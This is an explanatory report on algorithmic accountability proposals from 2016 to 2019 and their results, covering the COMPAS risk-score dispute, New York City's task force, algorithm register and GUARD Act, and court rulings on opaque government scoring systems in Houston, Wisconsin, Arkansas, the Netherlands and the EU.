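# Algorithmic accountability recommendations of 2016 to 2019: what was adopted and whether it worked

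## What was recommended between 2016 and 2019, and how to tell whether it worked

Algorithmic accountability is the principle that organisations should answer for the results when they use automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or materially shapes decisions about people. It became a public policy issue in the second half of the 2010s, as courts, welfare offices, schools and employers in the United States adopted these systems. Researchers and advocates responded with lists of proposals, the most prominent of which came from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. Its founders, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google, chaired a first symposium with the Obama White House in July 2016 (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, *AI Now 2017 Report*, 2017). A report with recommendations for research and policy followed that year,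 and another in each of the next three years.

### The cases behind the proposals

The case that drew the most attention was COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, reported that judges in nine states received such risk scores at sentencing. In one Wisconsin case, the prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal with a recommended year in county jail. After looking at the man's COMPAS scores, the judge overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions but treated the calculation as proprietary, so the defendant could not check it.

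New York State began scoring people on probation with COMPAS in 2001 but did not publish a comprehensive evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation left out race. The researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 and found that most had only one or two validity studies, often conducted by the tool's own developers.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out how the reporters did their own test. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of everyone whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to later criminal records, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new offence within two years. For the 7,214 defendants with two full years of records, the results for the two largest groups were these (the first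 row follows from ProPublica's published counts):

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (p) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of medium or high scores that proved right (v) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the score missed (m) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk (f) | 45% | 23% |

Angwin and colleagues rested their charge of bias on the last two rows. Northpointe rejected the analysis, and Criminal Justice Datasheets, a catalogue of datasets, notes that follow-up research challenged the conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about which row matters, because simple arithmetic ties the four together:

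f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, and a score is equally reliable and misses equally often in both, its false alarm rates must differ unless it makes no false alarms. The same tool can therefore pass one fairness test and fail another, so a law that requires a bias test without naming the measure leaves the result largely to whoever runs the test. The recorded reoffending rates may also be inaccurate, since they count people whom the police caught and charged, and uneven policing would distort them.

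COMPAS was one of many automated decision systems that governments bought. According to *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), governments bought such systems to save money, and many were untested and poorly designed for the task. Los Angeles County adopted a tool in 2013 to predict danger to children and, according to the report, reviewed it only after a child it had failed to flag died. Arkansas used a proprietary formula to set disabled people's hours of home care, and one woman's allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. The Houston school district judged teachers with a vendor's software, and no district employee could explain or reproduce the ratings.

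### The ten recommendations of October 2017

AI Now published its most quoted list on 18 October 2017. In plain words, it came to this:

| | Addressed to | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education | Stop using black-box systems, whether bought in or built in-house; at the least, open them to outside scrutiny |
| 2 | Companies | Run trials before release to make sure a system will not amplify bias and error; publish the methods and results |
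| 3 | Companies | Keep monitoring a system after release, across different communities, and answer to the public for what they find |
| 4 | Researchers and policymakers | Study, and make policy on, AI in hiring and in the management of workers |
| 5 | The field at large | Set standards for recording where training data comes from and how people develop and use it |
| 6 | Researchers on bias | Work with specialists in law, medicine and the social sciences instead of looking for a one-time technical fix |
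| 7 | The field at large | Set standards for auditing systems in real use, and revise them periodically |
| 8 | Companies, universities and conferences | Publish data on the participation of women, minorities and other marginalised groups in AI research and development |
| 9 | The AI industry | Hire experts from outside computing and give them power over decisions |
| 10 | Those who write and adopt ethics codes | Back the codes with oversight, and tie them to everyday development, promotion and product release |

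A black-box system, in the first recommendation, is one whose workings or validation are hidden from the people it affects and from outside reviewers. The reason may be technical or legal. COMPAS, for example, is a questionnaire scored with a formula that was secret mainly because its maker claimed ownership of it. Campolo and colleagues also counted any system whose use nobody had reviewed or validated, which would include quite simple software.

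The report said such systems should at minimum be "available for public auditing, testing, and review, and subject to accountability standards". The press release (AI Now Institute, 2017) was more urgent, telling agencies to "immediately cease" using black-box systems, but also more lenient, because it offered validation, auditing *or* public review as ways forward. An agency with an unpublished validation study might satisfy the press release but would not satisfy the report. Crawford maintained in the AI Now Institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government* that an agency can disclose how a system works and performs while keeping the code private.

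The second recommendation was for pre-release trials, which test a system for errors and unequal results before anyone sells or uses it. *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, a companion article from the AI Now Institute, compared them with the trials that a new drug must undergo. The institute wanted the companies that profit from a system to lead the testing. It wanted the methods published because, it conceded, no standard ones existed, and it made its third recommendation because laboratory tests would miss some faults. The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drug regulator can read the trial results and refuse to let the product be sold, and AI Now did not propose giving anyone that power over software.

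None of the ten recommendations names a statute to pass, a regulator to enforce it or a penalty for ignoring it. Some are also easier to check than others. An outsider can find out whether a conference publishes figures on who takes part, or whether a company releases its test results, but whether the field has moved "beyond a narrowly technical approach" to bias is a matter of opinion.

### What the other lists added

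Nine months before AI Now made its recommendations, the US policy arm of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computing professionals, issued seven principles. The ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) covers awareness of bias, redress for people harmed, institutional responsibility, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, how it was collected, under what terms, and how it was changed and used. The council asked builders to describe how they gathered their training data and what biases might result. It wanted institutions to test routinely for discriminatory harm and encouraged them to publish the results. It also said that an institution should answer for an algorithm's decisions even if it cannot explain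 them in detail, a standard that can be applied without examining how the algorithm works. The council's chair, Stuart Shapiro, said in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that the principles could not guarantee unbiased results.

The ACM council and AI Now disagreed about secrecy. The ACM council accepted trade secrets, privacy and the risk of people gaming a system as grounds for showing data only to authorised reviewers. In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues at AI Now asked vendors selling to government to waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit. They also asked public buyers to insist on the waiver before signing. Such a contract term needs no new law, but the buyer must have enough bargaining power to hold out for it.

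In April 2018 the institute proposed that agencies carry out algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews of a system's likely effects, completed before use and usually published. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) divided the process into five stages: a review before the agency acquires the system, an initial public disclosure, a comment period, a period in which people can challenge the agency on due process grounds, and later renewal of the assessment. Reisman and colleagues modeled the process on environmental impact assessments and meant it to help communities decide where, or whether, a system is acceptable. That purpose depends mostly on the comment and challenge stages, because without them the agency would only be assessing itself.

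Recommendations had become more forceful by December 2018, when Whittaker and colleagues observed that ethics codes have "little measurable effect" on how people develop software unless companies tie them to accountability and workplace practice. They wanted governments to give existing regulators in fields such as health and education the power to audit AI, rather than create a single national AI agency. They also asked for national laws that set clear limits on facial recognition, and for companies to protect employees who organise, blow the whistle or refuse work on ethical grounds.

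A year later, the recommendations moved from limits to prohibitions. The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) made twelve recommendations. The first called for a ban on using affect recognition, software that claims to read emotion or personality from a face, in important decisions about people. The second called for a halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings such as policing, schools and employment until governments had studied the risks and regulated them. The institute also wanted technology workers to have a right to know what they are building, and impact assessments to cover climate, health and displacement as well as bias. It recommended two standard documents to researchers, both already designed by others: the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model.

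### Four levels of success

A recommendation can have "worked" in four senses, and each needs its own evidence. It is adopted when a legislature, agency or company commits to following it, which can be checked in the text of the law or policy. It is carried out when those bound by that text do what it requires, which can be checked in filed assessments, published test results and inspection records. It has changed conduct when someone acts differently as a result, for example when an agency drops a tool or a vendor rebuilds one. It has reduced harm when fewer people suffer wrong or discriminatory decisions, which only data on what happened to the people affected can show.

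Suppose a city council orders every department to publish an impact assessment before it uses software to rank families for emergency housing. The housing department decides that its ranking program only "advises" caseworkers, so it publishes no assessment. Caseworkers keep following the ranking, which still puts families with incomplete paperwork at the bottom, and just as many of those families wait in error as before. The order has met the first level, adoption, but none of the other three. A count of cities with algorithm laws would still include this city.

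The department could have reached the second level just by having its own staff write a favourable assessment. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a study of impact assessment in fields from the environment to privacy, warns that an assessment that relies on self-assessment and narrow technical metrics may fail to measure the harms people experience or to give them a way to contest those harms.

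Changed conduct doesn't prove reduced harm either. If the department scraps its program, caseworkers will rank the families by judgement, and the families gain only if the caseworkers make fewer or less serious mistakes than the program did. Angwin and colleagues made a similar point about courts, where people relied on instinct and personal bias before they had risk scores. Conduct can also change without a rule, since a vendor may withdraw a product after bad publicity.

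### Missing comparisons and uncertain causes

To tell whether a rule reduced harm, we need to know what would have happened without it. A law usually applies to every agency in its territory from the same day, which leaves no similar group for comparison. Comparing agencies that volunteer for scrutiny with those that don't can mislead, because the volunteers are likely to have been more careful already.

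It is hard to tell whether the risk scores themselves worked. Virginia brought a risk tool into sentencing in 2002, and Angwin and colleagues report that growth in its prison population slowed to 5 percent after 2005, from 31 percent over the previous decade. Supporters of the scores cite such figures, but crime, budgets and sentencing policy can also change a prison population, and the tool's effect can't be separated from theirs using the two growth rates alone. New Jersey replaced cash bail with a scoring system in 2017, and its pretrial population fell, but the end of cash bail might account for the whole fall.

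The "before" measurement is often missing too. Desmarais looked for American studies of racial bias in risk scores and found no substantial body of them. "The data do not exist," she told ProPublica. A state that never measured its errors by race cannot show that a later rule reduced them. Lawmakers could help by requiring a baseline measurement before a rule takes effect, or by starting the rule in some agencies earlier than in others.

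It is just as hard to show that a recommendation led to a law that resembles it. AI Now's companion article of October 2017 mentioned that the New York City Council was already considering a bill on the transparency and testing of algorithms, the bill that led to the city's task force, so the recommendations cannot have prompted its introduction. Impact assessments also had several sources. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* lists the European Union's data protection law and a Canadian government checklist among the forms they had taken, and cites both Reisman and colleagues and earlier work from 2017 by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Selbst was also an editor of AI Now's 2017 report. In a group that small, people share ideas before publishing them, so similar wording in two documents may mean only that the writers had talked to each other.

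In 2019, AI Now concluded that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers had been primarily responsible for pressuring companies and governments into setting limits, and that corporate ethics statements had not. That is plausible, but AI Now was one of the groups applying the pressure. Better evidence would be a committee report that cites a recommendation, testimony from the people who drafted the law, or distinctive wording from the recommendation that reappears in the law. Without such evidence, one can still establish that a law requires what AI Now or the ACM had asked for, but not whether it would have passed anyway.

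## New York City's attempts to open up the algorithms its agencies use

AI Now's first recommendation, on black-box systems in public agencies, had an early test in New York City, where the institute is based. On 24 August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the algorithms that agencies use to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The bill would have required each agency to publish the source code of these systems and let the public inspect and test them. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), AI Now's critical history of the episode, reports that Vacca was worried that he could not answer constituents who asked about the systems' results.

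Source code alone would have revealed only part of how a machine learning model behaves, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned from data, which programmers usually store separately. The right to test a system would have been more useful, because anyone could have changed one fact about a person and seen whether the result changed.

At a hearing that October, city officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as written and worried that it would weaken the security of city systems and help people game them. Most of the public speakers supported it. After negotiations, a compromise draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system and its purpose, with either a plan for releasing technical details or the reasons for withholding them. It also created a task force to study the subject. By 7 December only the task force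 remained in the bill. The Council passed it 47–0 four days later, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature.

The law asked the task force for advice on six matters:

- which systems the city should oversee
- how people could get an explanation of a decision
- how to find out whether a system affects some groups disproportionately
- what to do for those it harms
- what to tell the public about each system
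- whether the city could archive old systems

It did not oblige any agency to follow the advice.

### A task force with four examples

Mayor Bill de Blasio named the task force in May 2018. It had 17 members and three co-chairs, all city officials. Advocates and researchers had sent him a list of suggested members, and he appointed several people from it. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now was also a member.

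The task force's members spent much of the first year discussing what counts as an automated decision system. Local Law 49 covered any computerised algorithm that makes decisions or helps to make them. Read literally, that included a spreadsheet in which an employee adds up figures with a formula, an example given in the final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019). Some members thought such a wide definition would distract the city from the systems that mattered and make any rules unworkable. Others thought a narrower definition would leave out important systems.

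Whittaker argued that a system's purpose should determine whether it qualified, so even a spreadsheet could, MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reported in December 2019. MuckRock, a news organisation that specialises in public records requests, pointed out that a spreadsheet formula could have life-altering effects if an agency used it to decide who gets benefits. In Arkansas, a formula had already harmed disabled people by cutting their home care. But judging a system by its purpose requires knowing how the agency uses it, and the task force had trouble getting that information.

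In April 2019, nearly a year after the mayor named the task force's members, its chairs told a Council hearing that they had not reviewed any city systems. The city also had no plans to list its systems for the task force or the public. A week later, AI Now published its own list, compiled from press reports and public documents. Task force members who opposed looking at real examples cited legal, privacy, security and commercial obstacles. The city eventually created a legal review procedure, and the task force examined four examples from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

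The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force published its final report on 19 November 2019. It recommended a central body to guide agencies, a method for deciding which systems to address first, public reporting on those systems, an online portal for questions, and internal checks for disproportionate effects. The members did not agree on a new definition of automated decision systems, or on whether the central body should have any enforcement power. The task force conceded that it had sometimes chosen general recommendations over specific ones to reach consensus. The need for consensus also gave the agencies on the task force nearly a veto over rules that would bind them.

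AI Now's history appeared two weeks later as a "shadow report", a review of a government process by outside groups. Its contributors wrote it before seeing the official report, so it covers how the task force worked, not what it recommended. Richardson describes a public forum where the chairs cut public comment by half an hour, and summer meetings that the task force never advertised on its website. AI Now was not neutral, since it had campaigned for disclosure and its co-founder was a member of the task force. However, the official report confirms the two most serious complaints, that members saw only four systems and never agreed on a definition. A city spokeswoman, Laura Feyer, told MuckRock that the report nonetheless reflected "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations".

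De Blasio acted on one recommendation the same day, creating the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer by executive order. His successor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State's November 2025 article *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*.

### What agencies have to report

A week after the task force reported, Council member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make every agency report its automated decision systems once a year. The bill became Local Law 35 and gave New York an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems a government uses. The register is much like the list that the Council had dropped from Vacca's bill. The first year it covered was 2022.

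The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the register for 2025, breaks the law's definition into three criteria. An agency has to report a tool only if it meets all of them:

1. **Data analysis.** The tool uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method.
2. **Decision-making.** It makes decisions about policies and how to implement them, or helps to make them.
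3. **Public impact.** Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

The first criterion excludes the ordinary spreadsheet that troubled the task force. It may also exclude the kind that worried Whittaker. A fixed formula that adds up points to decide who gets home care involves no machine learning or prediction, although an agency could still report it as a "similar" method. The second criterion includes tools that only assist a decision, so an agency can't leave a tool out just because an employee makes the final decision.

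Agencies apply the criteria to their own algorithms. The technology office gives them guidance and prepares their submissions for publication, but it relies on them to report what they use.

### The entry for a child-welfare tool

In the register, the Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of child abuse, lists a tool called the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol. The agency first used it in May 2018, the same month de Blasio appointed the task force. The agency had a representative on the task force, but the tool was not among the four examples that members reviewed.

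The agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit has the staff to review about 3,000 of them, or 6 percent. The unit uses the tool to choose which ones. On the tenth day of an investigation, the tool estimates for each child the likelihood that the agency will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Each case gets the highest score among its children, and the unit reviews the highest-scoring cases. If reviewers find gaps in the paperwork or in the investigators' practice, they follow up with the field office.

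The entry also says that the agency built the tool itself, which means no vendor can claim a trade secret. The agency trained the model on 815,284 records from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022 and set aside another 205,241 for testing. It says that neither reviewers nor investigators see the scores, and that the tool plays no part in decisions about services for a family beyond selecting the case for review. In 2025 the agency retrained the model and extended it to families on a separate track called CARES.

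The entry includes no test results. It gives the number of records the agency used to test the model, but not how often the model's predictions came true. It also omits error rates by race or neighbourhood, which would show whether the tool wrongly singles out some families more than others. The entry has no evidence on whether the extra reviews protect children, and it gives parents no way to find out whether the tool selected their case.

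According to the entry, the model uses only the agency's own administrative records on past and current child-welfare involvement, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. But City & State reported that the tool uses neighbourhood and family size, which are correlated with income. Both accounts could be true if the agency's records contain addresses and household details or if the agency has since changed the model. A list of the model's variables would settle the question, but the entry doesn't include one.

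Even a complete list would not show what the model is predicting. The model is trained on allegations that the agency itself substantiated, so a family that is investigated more often has more chances to be recorded as a case of abuse. Recorded reoffending, the measure ProPublica used to test COMPAS, has the same weakness.

The entry explains the tool's purpose and place in the agency's work fairly well, but it leaves out the validation. If the entry were the only public document about the tool, the tool would still be a black box, as AI Now uses the term.

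### From 31 tools to 86

The register has grown every year:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools reported | 31 | 46 | 55 | 86 |
| Agencies reporting at least one | 11 | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Tools per reporting agency | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

In 2025, 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported no tools, including the housing authority and the departments of finance, buildings and probation. An agency may have reported none because it uses no such tools or because it decided its software does not meet the three criteria, and the register does not show which. The health department reported the most tools, 17, followed by the Mayor's Office with 12. The police department reported three.

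The technology office presents the record total as proof of the city's commitment to transparency, but the total can also rise because agencies are using more algorithms. *AI and the City* (2026), an article in the urban policy journal Vital City, notes that the Council passed the law just before ChatGPT came out, and the 2025 register includes the chatbot. At least one agency and four mayoral offices reported using it for tasks such as drafting emails and suggesting interview questions, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). Help with an email seems unlikely to materially affect anyone's rights or benefits, so some offices may be reporting more than the law requires.

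New participants account for very little of the latest increase. Two offices joined the process in 2025, and they contributed two of the 31 additional tools. The rest came from agencies that had taken part before, which either adopted new tools or disclosed old ones late. At least some of the increase came from newly adopted tools, because the children's services agency began using a model in February 2025 that ranks families already receiving its help by their risk of a future investigation.

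Comparing the 2025 register with earlier ones would show how much each of the two causes contributed. Each entry gives the date of first use, so a tool first used in 2023 but first listed in 2025 was disclosed late. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation publishes a chart that separates tools first used in 2025 from those in continued use. The chart measures adoption, but it does not show how many of the older tools were missing from previous registers.

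The office has at least improved the form. In the summer of 2025 it held four feedback sessions in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people, and then asked agencies to say how much autonomy each tool has and how often they use it. Evidence that the register has changed how agencies use algorithms is much harder to find. The best-known tool to be withdrawn is a $500,000 chatbot that advised business owners to break the law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, got rid of it after calling it "functionally unusable" and an example of waste. City Hall and the technology office did not answer when City & State asked whether they had found any other inappropriate uses of AI.

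### The state comptroller's follow-up

New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has audited the city's oversight of AI twice. His 2023 audit covered January 2019 to November 2022, sampled agencies including the police and children's services, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". His follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly implemented his recommendations (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 31 August 2026).

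DiNapoli credited the city with defining AI, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening a steering committee and starting to assess the risks of some tools. But the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal process for public concerns. Risk assessments were consultative or voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

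The technology office replied that it was reviewing the findings, and its spokesman pointed to the record number of tools in the latest register. This does not answer the criticism, because the register could still be incomplete. The task force had already recommended reporting by agencies, citywide policies and a single place to send questions in 2019. Nearly seven years later, the state's auditor found each of them missing or unfinished.

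### The GUARD Act and its office

The Council had already legislated on all three. On 25 November 2025 it passed the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure (GUARD) Act, a package of three bills. The main bill, which passed 48–0, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess the risks of algorithmic tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action, according to the summary in *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) on the bill-tracking site intro.nyc. The other two bills require the office to set minimum standards for AI that affects the public and to publish a list of the systems it has assessed, according to the Council's announcement of the vote.

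On paper, the GUARD Act goes well beyond Local Law 35, which only requires agencies to describe the tools they report, usually after putting them into use. Under the GUARD Act, someone outside the agency examines a tool before the agency uses it and can take corrective action if it causes harm. That power is close to the enforcement power that the task force could not agree on in 2019.

Much depends on details that the Council left to the office. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told the Council that the bills did not define the standards or set specific criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of the city, asked whether City Hall would give the office real influence and whether its reviews would be fast enough for agencies. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored two of the bills, thought staffing would decide whether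 the oversight was more than a slogan.

The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. If the office divided the 86 tools already in the register among them, each would have about 14 to review, and they would also have to review any new tools, handle complaints and draft standards.

The office missed its June 2026 deadline, and in July City & State found no sign that it existed. City Hall said that month that the work was moving ahead, but City & State reported at the end of August that City Hall had announced nothing more about the office's plans. The delay does not seem to come from hostility to the idea. Rashida Richardson, who edited the 2019 shadow report, is one of the mayor's senior technology advisers, and Gutiérrez said she was encouraged by their conversations.

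In October the Council turned to private companies and called Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing on the dangers of AI. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Council's speaker had proposed ten more bills, including one that would bar businesses from selling or deploying an AI system in the city without third-party validation. Four city officials were due to attend the hearing, two of them from the technology office. None was from the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which, as far as the public record shows, had not yet begun work.

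## Court rulings against opaque government decisions

While New York spent years deciding what its agencies should disclose, people elsewhere sued agencies that had used black-box systems on them. In the United States, they relied mainly on due process, the constitutional rule that government must give people fair notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property. A court applying this rule to a score from such a system has to decide how much a person must know about the score to contest it, and whether a vendor can withhold that information as a trade secret.

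### The Houston teachers

In the 2011–12 school year the Houston school district began rating teachers with EVAAS, software made by the company SAS. It compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the results into five ratings, with the lowest for results below −2. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it reported that 20 to 25 percent of them left in each of the first three years.

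The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in the Southern District of Texas, rejected three of their four claims before trial. One rejected claim was that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers' expert had also agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that EVAAS was a bad measure.

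The surviving claim was that teachers could not check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would get. The district also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' ratings. Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had won their case because they could not retest the urine samples used to fire them.

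The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but held that they did not excuse the district from its duties to its employees. The remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This gives public employers a strong reason to demand openness before signing a contract, as AI Now urged public buyers to do the following year.

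The district settled in October 2017, before the case reached trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016, before the ruling. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. This is the winning side's account, but it is plausible. The district had told the court it was still considering EVAAS for the future, so the lawsuit may have done more to prevent the system's return than to end its first use.

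### COMPAS in Wisconsin

A similar argument had failed in Wisconsin a year earlier. Eric Loomis (not the Wisconsin defendant in ProPublica's investigation) pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

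Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it held that Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers in his report and dispute the resulting scores. He could not see how the formula weighted the answers, so he could not check how it produced those scores.

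The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the scores may not settle whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Any report that includes them must carry five written warnings:

- The vendor has refused to disclose how it weights the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
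- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The vendor designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. That is hard for a judge to know and almost impossible for a defendant to disprove. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that neither side's lawyers could explain much about how COMPAS works. Her colleagues had still refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, and COMPAS stayed in use.

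The outcomes of the two cases depended largely on how much the score influenced the decision. Smith said the tool did not determine the result in Loomis's case. Houston tried the same defence, calling EVAAS only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but its written targets for removing low-scoring teachers contradicted this. An agency that calls a score advisory and sets no such targets has a better chance of keeping the formula secret.

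### Home care in Arkansas

An Arkansas agency that used a formula to cut disabled people's hours of home care lost in court because of how it had adopted the formula. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to set the hours that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, would pay for. The agency then switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the lawyers who fought the system, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the home care programme faced cuts.

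Seven of them sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the agency had given the public too little detail about RUGs when it made the rule. Within two weeks the judge barred the agency from using RUGs to reduce those seven people's hours. That November the state's supreme court upheld the order protecting the plaintiffs, who alleged an average cut of 43 percent (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). In May 2018 the judge barred RUGs for everyone in the state until the agency adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

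A ruling based on defective notice gives limited protection, because the agency can fix the notice and bring back the same algorithm. But the litigation also exposed faults that the affected people could hardly have found themselves. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. According to the lawyer's account, a federal trial also led to better explanations of the cuts, and the legislature told the agency to get rid of the system.

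In January 2019 the agency introduced another algorithm. According to the court record in *Elder v. Putnam*, a nurse employed by the company Optum asks a set of questions, the algorithm sorts people into tiers based on the answers, and the agency then allocates services. Ginger Elder sued four months later, and two other people joined the case in 2020. All three had received 30 to 33 hours of care a week under the programme before the state changed its system, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022). They appealed against their cuts and asked to keep their care in the meantime, but the agency made the cuts anyway and left them without home care for several months.

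The state settled in July 2023 for $460,000, including $120,000 for each plaintiff (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). It also agreed to continue benefits automatically for anyone who appeals on time, unless they opt out. This helps people who never join a lawsuit, because a mistaken cut they appeal no longer takes effect before someone has reviewed it. The announced terms cover notices and appeals but do not require changes to the algorithm.

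### The Dutch fraud-detection system

In the Netherlands, campaigners challenged the law behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) instead of one person's score. The system combined records from different public bodies to flag possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Each risk indicator added points, and a total above a set threshold could lead to a risk report on a person. The government could keep the report for two years and did not have to tell the person about it. Officials had run an earlier version in an environment they called the "black box".

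Civil rights groups and two writers sued in March 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them. The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree but refused to reveal the indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges said they therefore could not check the description.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the convention. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify linking people's data. But without knowing how the model worked, it could not tell whether the intrusion was proportionate, or whether SyRI was singling people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court declared that the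 law had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

Secrecy hurt the government in The Hague and the defendant in Wisconsin, mainly because each bore the burden of proof. Under Article 8, a government must justify an intrusion into private life, which is difficult if it won't show how the intrusion works. Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that his judge had relied on an improper factor.

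### The European right concerning automated decisions

The claimants in The Hague also invoked Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. The court found that a risk report significantly affected people's private lives, but did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

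The word "solely" seems easy to evade, since an organisation can have an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023. As Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case, which concerned the scores that the German credit agency SCHUFA gives to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a rejected borrower could face a lender that doesn't know how the score works and an agency that has no duty to explain it.

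The court's reasoning could also apply to a public agency that calls its software advisory but whose staff nearly always follow the software's score. A challenger would still have to show how heavily the staff rely on the score, and the agency holds most of that evidence.

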